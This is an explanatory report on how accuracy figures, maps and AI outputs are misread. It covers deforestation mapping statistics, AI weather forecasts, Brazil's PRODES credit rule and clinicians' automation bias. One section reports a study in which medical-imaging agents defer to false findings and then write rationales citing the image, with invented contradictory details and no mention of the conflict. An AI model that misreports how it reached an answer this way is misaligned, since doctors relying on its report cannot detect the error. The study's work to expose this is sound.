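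Even a modest shift can make the map wrong about most of the land it marks as cleared. If specificity falls from 99% to 97% in the dry season and sensitivity stays at 90%, the classifier maps 38,700 hectares as cleared, but only 23% of that area has actually been cleared. Overall accuracy falls only from 98.9% to 96.9%, which a reader could easily mistake for a minor loss.

### The choice of threshold

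Most classifiers produce a score for each pixel, and the developer picks the threshold above which a pixel counts as cleared. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on that threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the forest classifier's sensitivity to 70% and raises its specificity to 99.8%. The map then marks 8,980 hectares as cleared, and 78% of them are real clearings. Overall accuracy rises to 99.5%, but the map misses 3,000 hectares of clearing instead of 1,000.

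A developer who picks the threshold by overall accuracy will choose the stricter one, but an agency trying to stop illegal logging before it spreads may prefer the looser one. As with the flood map, the better choice depends on how much each kind of error harms the user.

The choice of threshold can also bias the published accuracy figures. If a developer tries many thresholds on the test data and reports the result for the best one, some of that threshold's apparent advantage will be luck, which won't recur on new data. Developers can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of data and measuring accuracy on another.

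### Cloud and gaps reported as "nothing found"

A classifier of ordinary satellite images can't detect a forest clearing under cloud. If the map has only two colours, for "cleared" and "not cleared", its maker has to choose one for the cloudy pixels, and "not cleared" is the natural default. The reader then can't tell which of the areas marked "not cleared" were hidden by cloud.

Suppose cloud hides a fifth of the region all season, and clearing is as common under the cloud as elsewhere. The clearing shown on the map falls from 18,900 to 15,120 hectares. Anyone comparing that figure with one from a clear year would report a 20% fall in clearing, even though the actual amount was the same. Adding a third colour for "not observed", or stating what share of the region was visible to the satellite, would prevent the mistake.

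Cloud also affects the reference data. Olofsson and colleagues note that a place whose true class nobody can determine has, in effect, no chance of entering the sample. They ask analysts to report how much of the sample was lost to cloud, and accept that if a large part of the region is missing, analysts can only use their judgment to decide whether the rest represents it. That judgment matters if loggers prefer the rainy season, when cloud is more likely to hide their work.

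### Recovering the true area

A map with all these faults can still help someone measure the cleared area. The method that Olofsson and colleagues recommend takes a random sample of points within each map class and has people determine what is really there. It then weights each result by the share of the region that the class covers:

estimated share of the region that is cleared = Σ_i W_i × (n_i,cleared ÷ n_i)

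Here W_i is the share of the region that the map puts in class i, n_i is the number of points checked in that class, and n_i,cleared is the number of those found to be cleared. Multiplying the result by the region's area in hectares gives the estimated cleared area.

Suppose a team checks 420 points on land mapped as cleared and finds that 200 are. It checks 981 points on the remaining land and finds one clearing that the map missed. These results match the true rates in the region, and the estimate is

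0.0189 × (200 ÷ 420) + 0.9811 × (1 ÷ 981) = 0.0100,

or 10,000 hectares, which is correct, although the map alone gave 18,900.

Another sample would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures this variation:

standard error = √[ Σ_i W_i² × p_i × (1 − p_i) ÷ (n_i − 1) ], where p_i = n_i,cleared ÷ n_i

The standard error is 0.0011, or about 1,100 hectares. The approximate 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from about 7,800 to 12,200 hectares. The mapped figure is far outside this range.

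Most of the uncertainty comes from the one clearing that the map missed, because each point checked on land mapped as uncleared represents 1,000 hectares. The team had a 37% chance of finding no missed clearings. With 200 clearings among the other points, it would then have estimated 9,000 hectares, with an interval from 8,100 to 9,900 that excludes the true area. The formula is reliable only when the sample contains more than a few missed cases, so a map of something rare needs many checks where the map doesn't show it.

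The weights also affect accuracy figures. Of the 201 clearings in the sample, the map had marked 200. A tester using these raw counts would report a sensitivity of 99.5%, but the true figure is 90%, because the team deliberately checked a far larger share of the land mapped as cleared than of other land. Olofsson and colleagues therefore ask for results as proportions of area instead of sample counts. They also advise strongly against kappa, a popular measure that adjusts accuracy for chance agreement, partly because it doesn't describe the accuracy a user of the map would encounter.

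### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have since developed a more general way to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted observations. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, start from the average of the predictions and subtract the average error, which they measure where the truth is known:

estimate = average prediction on unlabelled cases − average of (prediction − truth) on labelled cases

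The second term is called the rectifier. In the forest region, the map classifies 1.89% of the land as cleared. Checking a random sample of points would show, on average, that this is 0.89 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 1.00%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference on the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015. They had predictions based on satellite images and 1,596 trusted labels for parcels of land, which other researchers had collected largely through field visits. In each of 100 trials, they drew some of the labels at random, treated the remaining parcels as unlabelled, and computed a confidence interval in three ways. Predictions alone gave a narrow interval that missed the true figure. Labels alone gave a wide interval that contained it. Prediction-powered inference, which combines the two, gave an interval that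 contained the true figure and was narrower than the one from labels alone. The method needed 21 labels to show that any deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 without the predictions.

They proved that the interval contains the true value at the stated rate, whatever the quality of the predictions. But it isn't always narrower than the interval from the labels alone. The predictions narrow it only if their errors vary less than the thing they predict, and in the forest example the errors vary slightly more. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions an adjustable weight. The best weight for the forest map is a little under a half.

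| How the team uses 1,401 checked points | Standard error (hectares) |
|---|---|
| Random points, no map | 2,660 |
| Random points, map at full weight | 2,780 |
| Random points, map at its best weight | 2,020 |
| 420 points on land mapped as cleared, 981 on the rest | 1,100 |

Without the map, the team would need nearly six times as many points to match the last row. So a map that is wrong about most of the hectares it marks is still very useful if someone checks it and uses it to choose where to check.

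In the Amazon data, the weight made almost no difference, because the predictions were very accurate. Later refinements have brought smaller gains. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025), which uses decision trees, reports that with 800 labels its intervals for Amazon deforestation are 9% narrower than those of *PPI++*, about the same improvement as adding a fifth more labels. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Area and Effect Size Estimation from Remote Sensing Maps* compared methods of this kind, including the one from Olofsson and colleagues, across five uses of satellite maps. The methods gave more reliable estimates than the map alone, and generally less uncertain ones than the checked points alone.

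The guarantee depends on how the analyst obtained the labels. In the basic method, the labelled and unlabelled cases must be random samples from the same population. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to two kinds of distribution shift. In the first, the mix of cases changes, such as when the unlabelled parcels include more hillsides, and analysts can reweight the labelled cases to match. In the second, only the frequency of each class changes. Neither extension covers a new sensor that makes the same clearing look different.

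These methods also correct only the totals, so the individual pixels can still be wrong. A government can get a sound figure for its annual forest loss from a poor map, but a ranger who drives to one of the mapped clearings still has only a 48% chance of finding a clearing there.

### Weather records

Researchers disagree about distribution shift in AI weather forecasting and about how to test for it. The models learn from decades of past weather, but a record-breaking event is by definition more extreme than anything previously recorded at that location.

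*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The comparison used every case in 2018 and 2020 in which temperature or wind at a location went beyond its 1979–2017 range for that month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring places during the same event.

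Most of the AI models beat HRES, a physics-based weather model, on the full data for 2020, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking weather at nearly every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records, and those they did forecast were too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts for each location had a soft upper limit. The AI models also tended to go wrong on the same events, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

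*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is unfair. Developers trained these AI models to minimise squared error, which they do by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 34°C or 40°C, and the record is 38°C. The forecast that minimises squared error is 37°C, which is below the record despite an even chance of breaking it. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it might give 40°C. By the definitions used here, the 37°C forecast is a misreport if the model's developer presents it as the likely high. If the developer presents it as an average, the output is correct, and a city that cancels its heat warning because of it has misread it.

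Wessel and colleagues therefore tested AI systems that produce an ensemble, a set of many forecasts from which a user can calculate the probability of a record. They compared two of these systems, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They scored each system by the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext2 scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble and WeatherGen scored 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2.

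The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested single forecasts, and their result still matters to anyone who uses those models that way. Wessel and colleagues are probably right that averaging explains part of the result. They also argue that selecting record events after the fact favours a forecast like HRES, but Zhang and colleagues had checked for that by selecting cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. Wessel and colleagues studied one year and one variable, and they don't rule out that AI models have trouble going beyond their training data. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too.

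The average improvement also hides differences between regions. WeatherGen's advantage on heat records was only 1–2% in Australia and in the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, so a weather service there would learn little from the global average.

The choice of reference data mattered just as much. Researchers usually check global forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Wessel and colleagues used two: ERA5, which contained 622,799 heat records for 2022, and the starting points of the HRES forecasts, which contained 795,818. Only 317,268 records were in both. The AI systems clearly won when judged by the HRES data, but they lost most of that advantage when judged by ERA5, and at some lead times the physics-based ensemble forecast the records better. An AI model trained on ERA5 won on ERA5 but came last on the HRES data.

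Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI systems again did better, by 7–19% on records. But about half of the station records (50–52%) were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI systems missed far fewer records when judged by the HRES data. Part of the reason is presumably that a forecast for a whole grid cell smooths out the local heat that a station measures. Overall, the AI systems did better on the HRES data and at the stations, but not consistently on ERA5. Even where they did better, their miss rate depended heavily on the reference data, and a city needs to know that rate to plan its heat warnings.

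### When a language model writes the report

An agent built on a language model can run other tools, interpret their outputs and write up the result. The write-up may also misreport how the agent reached its answer.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested how four models from Anthropic's Claude family respond to false findings. Each model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images, with a short rationale. It then answered again after receiving a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. In one version, the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could choose to call. In the other, it was a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

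Among questions that a model had first answered correctly, the radiologist's supposed opinion led the models to switch to the wrong answer in 77–89% of cases. The effect of the tool's output varied more, with the weakest model switching in 83% of cases and the strongest in 1 of 13. One of the models in between looked more resistant than it was, because in nearly half the cases it never called the tool and so never received the false finding. The experiment can't show whether the models deferred to a human expert or gave more weight to text in the conversation, because it changed both factors at once.

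The rationales are more worrying than the wrong answers. When models switched to a wrong answer, they almost never recorded that the radiologist's false opinion conflicted with their own reading of the image. In most of these cases, they cited the image as the basis for the new answer. The strongest model first reported that the diaphragm kept its normal curve, with "no flattening to suggest hyperinflation". After receiving the false opinion, it described "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" in the same image. A doctor who read only the second rationale would take it for an independent reading that confirmed the radiologist's opinion.

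This small pilot fell far short of its planned 251 cases, the false findings were artificial, and one of the four tested models classified the rationales, though no human checked its classifications. The percentages are therefore rough, and yes-or-no questions about an image are much simpler than a full scientific analysis. The researchers never asked the models to mention conflicts, to avoid prompting them, so a report form with a field for conflicting evidence might do better. Telling the models to verify the tool's findings against the image reduced wrong switches in three of the four, although the samples were too small to be sure of the effect. The models that still switched cited the image every time and never mentioned a conflict. A reader would need the agent's first answer and the tool's raw output alongside the final report to detect such a switch.

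## How is a sound result misread on its way to a decision?

A correct result can still lead to a bad decision if somebody takes it to mean more than it does. The risk grows as more people handle the result. For example, an analyst maps a clearing, a ministry turns the map into a list of farms, a bank clerk looks up a farm on the list, and the farmer doesn't get a loan. The clerk has probably never seen the map or the notes that came with it.

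### Forms of misreading

People can misread a map of cleared land in several ways, even when its maker has drawn the clearings correctly and reported the map's error rates honestly.

| Misreading | Correct output | What the reader concludes |
|---|---|---|
| A category taken for a verdict | The vegetation on this farm is gone | The farmer broke the law |
| A probability inverted | The map flags 5% of farms that have no clearing | 95% of flagged farms have clearing |
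| A caveat lost between offices | There is clearing here, but check the farm boundary first | There is clearing on this farm |
| An old result taken as current | The land was bare in 2020 | The land is bare now |
| Silence taken as safety | The farm is not on the list | Nobody has cleared anything there |

The mapmaker can prevent some of these misreadings, such as by dating every clearing or giving unobserved land its own colour. Lost caveats are harder to prevent, because the mapmaker doesn't control what the next office copies. If that office's spreadsheet has a column for hectares but none for caveats, the caveats will be lost however clearly they were written.

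### What doctors make of a positive test

To test whether professionals invert probabilities, Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues asked 61 doctors, trainees and medical students at a Boston-area hospital a short question (*Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, 2014). A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, if you know nothing else about them?

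A person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 healthy people test positive, so at most one in about 51 positive results is correct. Only 14 of the 61 people asked got this right. The most common answer, from 27 of them, was 95%.

This was a small survey about an imaginary disease, and doctors usually know something about their patients. A bank clerk with a list of flagged farms may be closer to the situation in the question, because the flag may be all she knows about the land.

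### The Baltimore County gun alert

On 20 October 2025, software that scans school camera footage for weapons flagged a student's crisp packet as a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Reviewers in the school district's security department saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal, who later wrote to families that she had not realised the alert was cancelled, contacted the school's police officer, who called the local police. Officers arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched the 16-year-old before finding that he was unarmed.

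The original alert was wrong, and human reviewers corrected it to "no weapon". The student was harmed because the principal acted on the alert rather than the correction. Omnilert, which makes the software, acknowledged the false detection but said the process had worked as intended. That is defensible if the process ends with the reviewers' verdict, but the student's safety also depended on that verdict reaching everyone who had seen the alert.

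A district can reduce this risk by sending cancellations to everyone who received the alert and having staff check the alert's current status before they call the police. It could also withhold alerts until a reviewer has confirmed them, but that would delay the response when the gun is real.

### A Brazilian map that became a credit check

INPE, Brazil's National Institute for Space Research, maps cleared native vegetation every year in a programme called PRODES. According to Nassar (2026), *Paradoxo do Prodes, eficiência no monitoramento, lentidão na regularização*, the Amazon survey began in the late 1980s and the survey of the Cerrado, Brazil's central savanna, began in 2018. INPE began releasing data for the other biomes in 2022.

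PRODES has traditionally mapped clearings by having trained interpreters, not machine learning, trace their edges on satellite images. The case still bears on AI tools because a bank would face the same problem if a neural network had drawn the same outlines.

The government had long used PRODES to track deforestation and shape policy. In December 2024 the National Monetary Council, made up of the finance and planning ministers and the president of the central bank, extended its use to rural credit, much of which is subsidised. Before lending, banks would have to check whether anyone had cleared native vegetation on the property after 31 July 2019. The council first set the start for January 2026, then moved it to 1 April 2026 for properties larger than four fiscal modules. A fiscal module is between 5 and 110 hectares, depending on the municipality.

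The banks consult a list, so they don't have to interpret the satellite map themselves. The environment ministry (MMA) makes the list by laying the PRODES outlines over the farm boundaries that owners themselves declare in the CAR, a compulsory register.

Ministério da Fazenda's *Voto 82/2025–CMN* (2025), in which the finance ministry set out its reasons for the rule, gives the amount of clearing that the list tolerates:

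| Biome | Clearing tolerated since 31 July 2019 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 6.25 hectares |
| Cerrado, Pantanal | 5 hectares |
| Atlantic Forest, Pampa, Caatinga | 2 hectares |

The Amazon limit matches the smallest patch that PRODES was originally designed to detect there. But the ministry compares it with the total area of all patches since 2019, so seven patches of one hectare each are enough to put a farm on the list. The tolerance does not apply to farms under an environmental embargo, an official ban on using illegally cleared land.

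A flagged farmer can still get the loan but has to prove compliance. According to AP's *Brazilian banks to verify satellite deforestation data for rural credit*, the proof can be a clearing permit, a plan to restore the land, or a technical report based on remote sensing. The Brazilian Federation of Banks told AP that lending would continue once farmers provided it.

### How the caveats got lost

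The environment ministry's *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia*, which explains how the ministry makes the list, opens with a disclaimer that an overlap between a clearing and a farm creates no presumption of illegality. Whether the clearing was legal depends on other facts, such as whether it had a valid permit.

But the same note also describes a results column that lists all the "impediments" found on each farm, and the credit rule is in a section of the Rural Credit Manual titled "Social, Environmental and Climatic Impediments". A clerk who reads "impediments" in both places has little reason to think the legality of the clearing is still undecided.

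Another column is easy to read backwards. Its name means "within criterion", and "yes" means that the clearing is *below* the limit. Someone who hadn't read the note could reasonably take "yes" to mean that the farm meets the criterion for a restriction.

PRODES shows only that vegetation was cleared, not whether the clearing was illegal. The press weakened or dropped this caveat when describing the rule. AP called the list a registry of areas with "potential illegal deforestation". Agência Brasil's *CMN adia bloqueio ambiental no crédito rural para 2027* (2026) described a rule against subsidised credit for producers with a record of illegal deforestation.

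The officials behind the rule knew about this limitation. Ministério da Fazenda describes a study that compared the flagged farms with federal permit records, and warns that the data cannot show conclusively whether the clearing was legal. One reason is that the records omit some permits issued by state agencies.

A technical caveat also seems to have been lost. INPE's *Uso de dados Prodes para avaliar conformidade ambiental* (2026) explains how to decide whether to disregard an overlap at the edge of a farm. Users should look at a strip 60 metres (two Landsat satellite pixels) wide inside the boundary and judge whether the overlap is within tolerance. MMA describes a "simple intersection" of the two layers and doesn't mention the strip.

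This difference could put the wrong farm on the list. Suppose a neighbour clears land up to a shared boundary, and the map is off by one pixel, or 30 metres. In the Atlantic Forest, 667 metres of boundary would be enough to create 2 hectares of apparent clearing on the wrong farm. In the Amazon, it would take about 2.1 kilometres to reach the 6.25-hectare limit.

The date of a clearing can also be misread. INPE's guidance is to take it from the date of the satellite image, but an image shows only that the vegetation was gone by that day. If cloud hid a farm throughout July 2019, trees felled in early July might first appear as missing in an August image, and the farmer would seem to have cleared the land after the cut-off.

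A grain buyer could also misread a farm's absence from the list as proof that it had no illegal clearing. The ministry initially left out properties of up to four fiscal modules, land-reform settlements and the territories of traditional communities. Ministério da Fazenda found that properties smaller than four modules made up 85% of those the rule might block and accounted for 33% of the cleared area. Owners of larger farms could clear several hectares without a permit and still stay below the limit.

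### Legal clearing, false detections and slow correction

Farm groups often combine several complaints about PRODES, although the remedies are different.

One complaint is that the list includes farmers who cleared their land legally. Brazil's Forest Code allows owners to clear some native vegetation with a permit. In these cases the map is right, and a bank that treats the farmer as an offender has misread it. Including permits in the list would help, since a more accurate map would not prevent this mistake. Nassar, who heads Brazil's vegetable-oil industry association, argues that government agencies should check the permits and publish the results for banks and buyers.

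Another complaint is about misreports, in which PRODES records clearing of native vegetation where none was cleared. In *Nota Técnica CNA Nº 09/2026*, written for Brazil's main farm confederation, the CNA, Goulart, Rios and Ananias (2026) describe cases in which farmers removed an old orchard, prepared fallow land for planting, or replaced eucalyptus with coffee. They don't say how many such cases there were.

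*CMN endurece regras do Proagro e adia exigências ambientais para crédito* (Pastl and Loeblein, 2026) quotes a lawyer who points out that land hit by the 2024 floods in Rio Grande do Sul may be flagged in PRODES. If the floods destroyed native vegetation, the loss is real, but it would be a mistake to blame the farmer for it.

False detections are probably more common in some biomes than in others. In Nassar's experience, they are rare in the Amazon but recurrent in the Cerrado. This is one practitioner's impression, and he represents crop buyers, who have their own interest in a public map for checking suppliers. INPE's *Nota sobre a acuracia dos dados Prodes* (2026) defends the data, saying the uncertainties are quantified, transparent and within internationally acceptable standards.

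Because clearing is rare, an overall accuracy figure for each biome would not tell a bank how far to trust a flag. The bank needs to know the precision of the flags. To judge how many flagged farmers broke the law, it also needs to know how much of the real clearing was illegal:

share of flagged farms with illegal clearing = share with real clearing × share of those where the clearing was illegal

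If, say, 90% of the flagged farms had real clearing, and the clearing was illegal on 60% of those, 54% of the flagged farmers would have broken the law. A bank that took the first figure as the share of offenders would overestimate their number by two-thirds.

The phrase "false positive" can hide the difference between a mapping error and real clearing whose legality nobody has checked. Abrapa (2026), the cotton growers' association, cites an estimate by Datagro, an agricultural consultancy, that more than 5 million rural producers could show a false positive because of imprecise PRODES data. Brazil's 2017 agricultural census counted about 5.1 million farms, so PRODES could be wrong about nearly every farmer in the country if the estimate is taken literally. The estimate more plausibly counts flags, including many on real clearing of unchecked legality. If so, most of the flags may not be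 mapping errors.

The remaining complaint is that corrections take too long. A farmer who needs money for seed gains little from proving the map wrong after the planting season. Nassar says that INPE is slow to issue the reports that settle disputed flags, which can jeopardise a loan. Goulart and colleagues claim that farmers who had done nothing wrong lost access to credit and insurance because proving their innocence was so difficult and slow. Their note is dated 1 April 2026, the day the check became compulsory, so some banks and insurers were presumably already acting on PRODES.

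Errors can also come from the register of farm boundaries. Goulart and colleagues say the state has analysed and validated only 7.2% of registrations. A farmer may therefore have to correct a boundary with one agency and a PRODES outline with another before the bank will lend.

Nassar thinks the rule's biggest flaw was that it gave farmers no quick way to become eligible again. He points to agreements in the Amazon, including one for grain in the state of Pará, that use PRODES but let farmers regain eligibility quickly. Bills in Congress would restrict the use of PRODES. According to Nassar, a Senate bill would forbid using it to check whether land had been cleared, while a bill in the lower house would ban penalties based on remote detection and require prior notice. He says PRODES would then be only a tool for "informative monitoring".

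### The court case and the delay

On 15 April 2026, the CNA asked Brazil's Supreme Court to suspend the rule as part of ADPF 1.228, a case that began in 2025 as a challenge to a 2024 decree. Brazil 247's *Agronegócio recorre ao STF contra bloqueio de crédito rural para quem desmatar* reports the CNA's argument that the rule presumes guilt and allows farmers to show they complied with the law only after they have been penalised. The CNA also objects that banks have no deadline for assessing the farmers' evidence.

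Legal 500's *Regularidade ambiental como condição de crédito* (2026) sets out the government's reply that the check is an objective test of eligibility and a way to manage credit risk, not a penalty. Ibama, the federal environmental agency, must embargo illegally cleared land, and a farmer who can't use the land may be unable to repay the loan. According to Brazil 247, the environment ministry says that the data are public and transparent, and that owners can request a revision and submit a technical report.

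The argument about credit risk is reasonable where the clearing was illegal. It is weaker when there is only a flag, because the clearing may have been legal, and legal clearing gives Ibama no reason to impose an embargo. Legal 500 also points out that by denying that the rule is a penalty, the government avoids the safeguards a penalty would require, such as a prior hearing and the presumption of innocence. The farmer then has to prove that the flag poses no risk to the loan, whether or not the law treats the flag as a decision.

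On 12 May, about six weeks after the check began, the National Monetary Council postponed it. Banco Central do Brasil's *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026) sets new dates according to the size of the property:

| Size of property | Check begins |
|---|---|
| More than 15 fiscal modules | 4 January 2027 |
| More than 4 and up to 15 | 1 July 2027 |
| Up to 4 | 3 January 2028 |

The 2028 date also applies to land-reform settlements and traditional communities that are registered as collective properties. The resolution allows banks to accept more kinds of document, including agreements with state agencies to bring a property into compliance. But the rules still set no deadline for banks to assess these documents.

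Agência Brasil reports that the postponement followed pressure from farm groups. The finance ministry said it wanted to "calibrate" how the rule was applied, and the agriculture ministry said the delay would keep credit available to farmers who complied with the law. Farmers whose applications were refused during the six weeks could reapply.

The postponement also made the CNA's request less urgent. The government had already argued that the credit rule differed too much from the decree originally at issue to belong in the same case. The dispute was unresolved when Legal 500 published its account on 3 November 2026.

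While the check is suspended, wrongly flagged farmers can borrow more easily, but so can farmers who cleared land illegally. *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT* (Bronoski, 2026) reports that farms in Mato Grosso received subsidised credit that banks could have refused if the check had begun in January as planned. Some of the owners might have been able to produce a permit, so the flags alone don't show that the banks would have refused them credit.

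Evidence of illegality is stronger when it comes from an environmental agency. *BB e Sicredi liberaram crédito a fazenda no PI onde Ibama apontou* (Ojeda, 2026) describes loans for a farm in the state of Piauí where Ibama reported illegal clearing. Two loans totaling R$7.9 million went to a farmer Ibama had cited, and another of R$600,000 went to his wife.

The satellite alerts alone don't show the effect of the delay. Agência Brasil's *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais* reports an analysis by MapBiomas, which maps vegetation loss. It found that between 2019 and 2025, about 15% of public rural credit, or R$92.4 billion, went to properties with alerts for clearing or degradation. The article notes that an alert does not mean the loan was irregular. A federal audit reported by Brazil 247 found R$29.7 billion of rural credit with strong signs of environmental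 problems between 2021 and 2024. The two figures cover different years and use different criteria, and neither shows how much lending the check would have stopped.

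## Do the people who review the output catch its errors?

In Baltimore County, the reviewers spotted the false gun alert, and the harm came afterwards. Regulators expect reviewers to catch errors like this routinely. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone uses them. In experiments, reviewers catch some of a tool's errors and let others through. The share they let through varies widely, partly because researchers count errors differently.

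### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias doesn't require laziness or blind faith. It can grow out of habits that make sense most of the time.

Attention is limited, so people look less at whatever a tool seems to be handling, as one meteorologist did in the NOAA test. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier research links automation bias to multitasking. But people with only one task show it too, possibly because the output is hard to verify.

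Checking also takes effort. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* lists the work of verification among the main causes of overreliance, along with mental load and task complexity. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to check an output properly, and the tool is wrong once in 100 outputs. On average, there will be one error to find for every five hours she spends checking. If the developer improves the tool to one error in 1,000, there will be one for every 50 hours. Participants in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* worried about this kind of work, such as having to cross-check every area an AI highlights on a chest X-ray.

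Finally, reviewers who rarely see errors get little practice at recognising them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

A more accurate tool can therefore lead to more missed errors. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers catch 90% of its errors, they miss one error per 1,000 cases. If an improved version is wrong in 0.3% of cases but the reviewers have become less careful and catch only half of its errors, they miss 1.5 per 1,000.

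### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested automation bias by having 27 radiologists rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but still rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly.

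This experiment compared mammograms that had correct AI suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones. It didn't compare reading with and without AI, so part of the fall may have occurred because the second group of mammograms was harder to read. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of harm.

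*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include reading without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The table shows how often the readers rated those scans as unremarkable, the lowest level of suspicion.

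| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI marking |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false markings strongly affected the inexperienced readers and had no visible effect on the very experienced ones. But each group had only three readers, so one unusually careful or careless person could have changed the result considerably.

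### An AI that got steadily worse

These experiments mixed right and wrong outputs from the start. In practice, a tool may work well for months and then deteriorate, for example because of distribution shift. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice such a deterioration.

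The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants first read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its advice was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another clue that the system had broken down.

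The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI's own accuracy was 0%, so they overrode many of its errors. But half of them also classified each sound before they saw the advice, and this unaided accuracy did not decline significantly. In the last three blocks, these participants were less accurate with the advice than without it.

In the last block, this group got 52% correct, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. Its members had often recognised the sound correctly and then changed their answer. Schlicker and colleagues had expected the group to resist wrong advice better, because its members had already formed their own view.

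Their confidence ratings may explain why. As the AI got worse, they became less sure of the answers they gave before seeing its advice on each recording, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not vary the advertised figure.

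The experiment has other limitations. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students. All participants saw the four blocks in the same order, and in the last block the researchers changed both the AI's accuracy and the pictures. A real malfunction may also develop more slowly or less regularly, and so presumably be harder to spot.

### When following the tool is reasonable

In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, but the participants who used it were right only 81% of the time. They would have scored higher by copying all of the AI's answers, although they would then have caught none of its errors.

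These goals can conflict. Suppose each case has two possible answers, a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor working alone is right in 80, and the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 72 | 18 |
| Tool wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the tool disagree in 26 cases, and the tool is right in 18 of them. If she can't tell when the tool is right, she should follow it every time they disagree. She will then be right in 90 cases, but her review will add nothing.

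If the tool's accuracy drops to 60%, they will disagree in 44 cases, and she will be right in 32 of them. She should then trust her own judgment when they disagree, but to do that she has to know that the tool has deteriorated. Only six of the 48 participants in the heart-sound experiment reported a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18.

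Some researchers count every switch to a wrong answer as automation bias, but a switch may be the unlucky result of a sensible policy of relying on the tool. It is a bias when the person had good enough evidence against the tool and did not use it. The wrong answer is equally harmful to the patient in both cases.

### Doctors who could see the outcomes

The participants in the heart-sound experiment could judge the AI only by their own hearing. Doctors who treat patients can also see who recovers, which should eventually reveal a bad tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 223 physicians.

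Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The drug worked equally well regardless of the label.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

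| | Label | Patients treated | Rated effectiveness | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug (105 physicians) | High | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| | Low | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug (118 physicians) | High | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| | Low | 37% | 47 | 0 |

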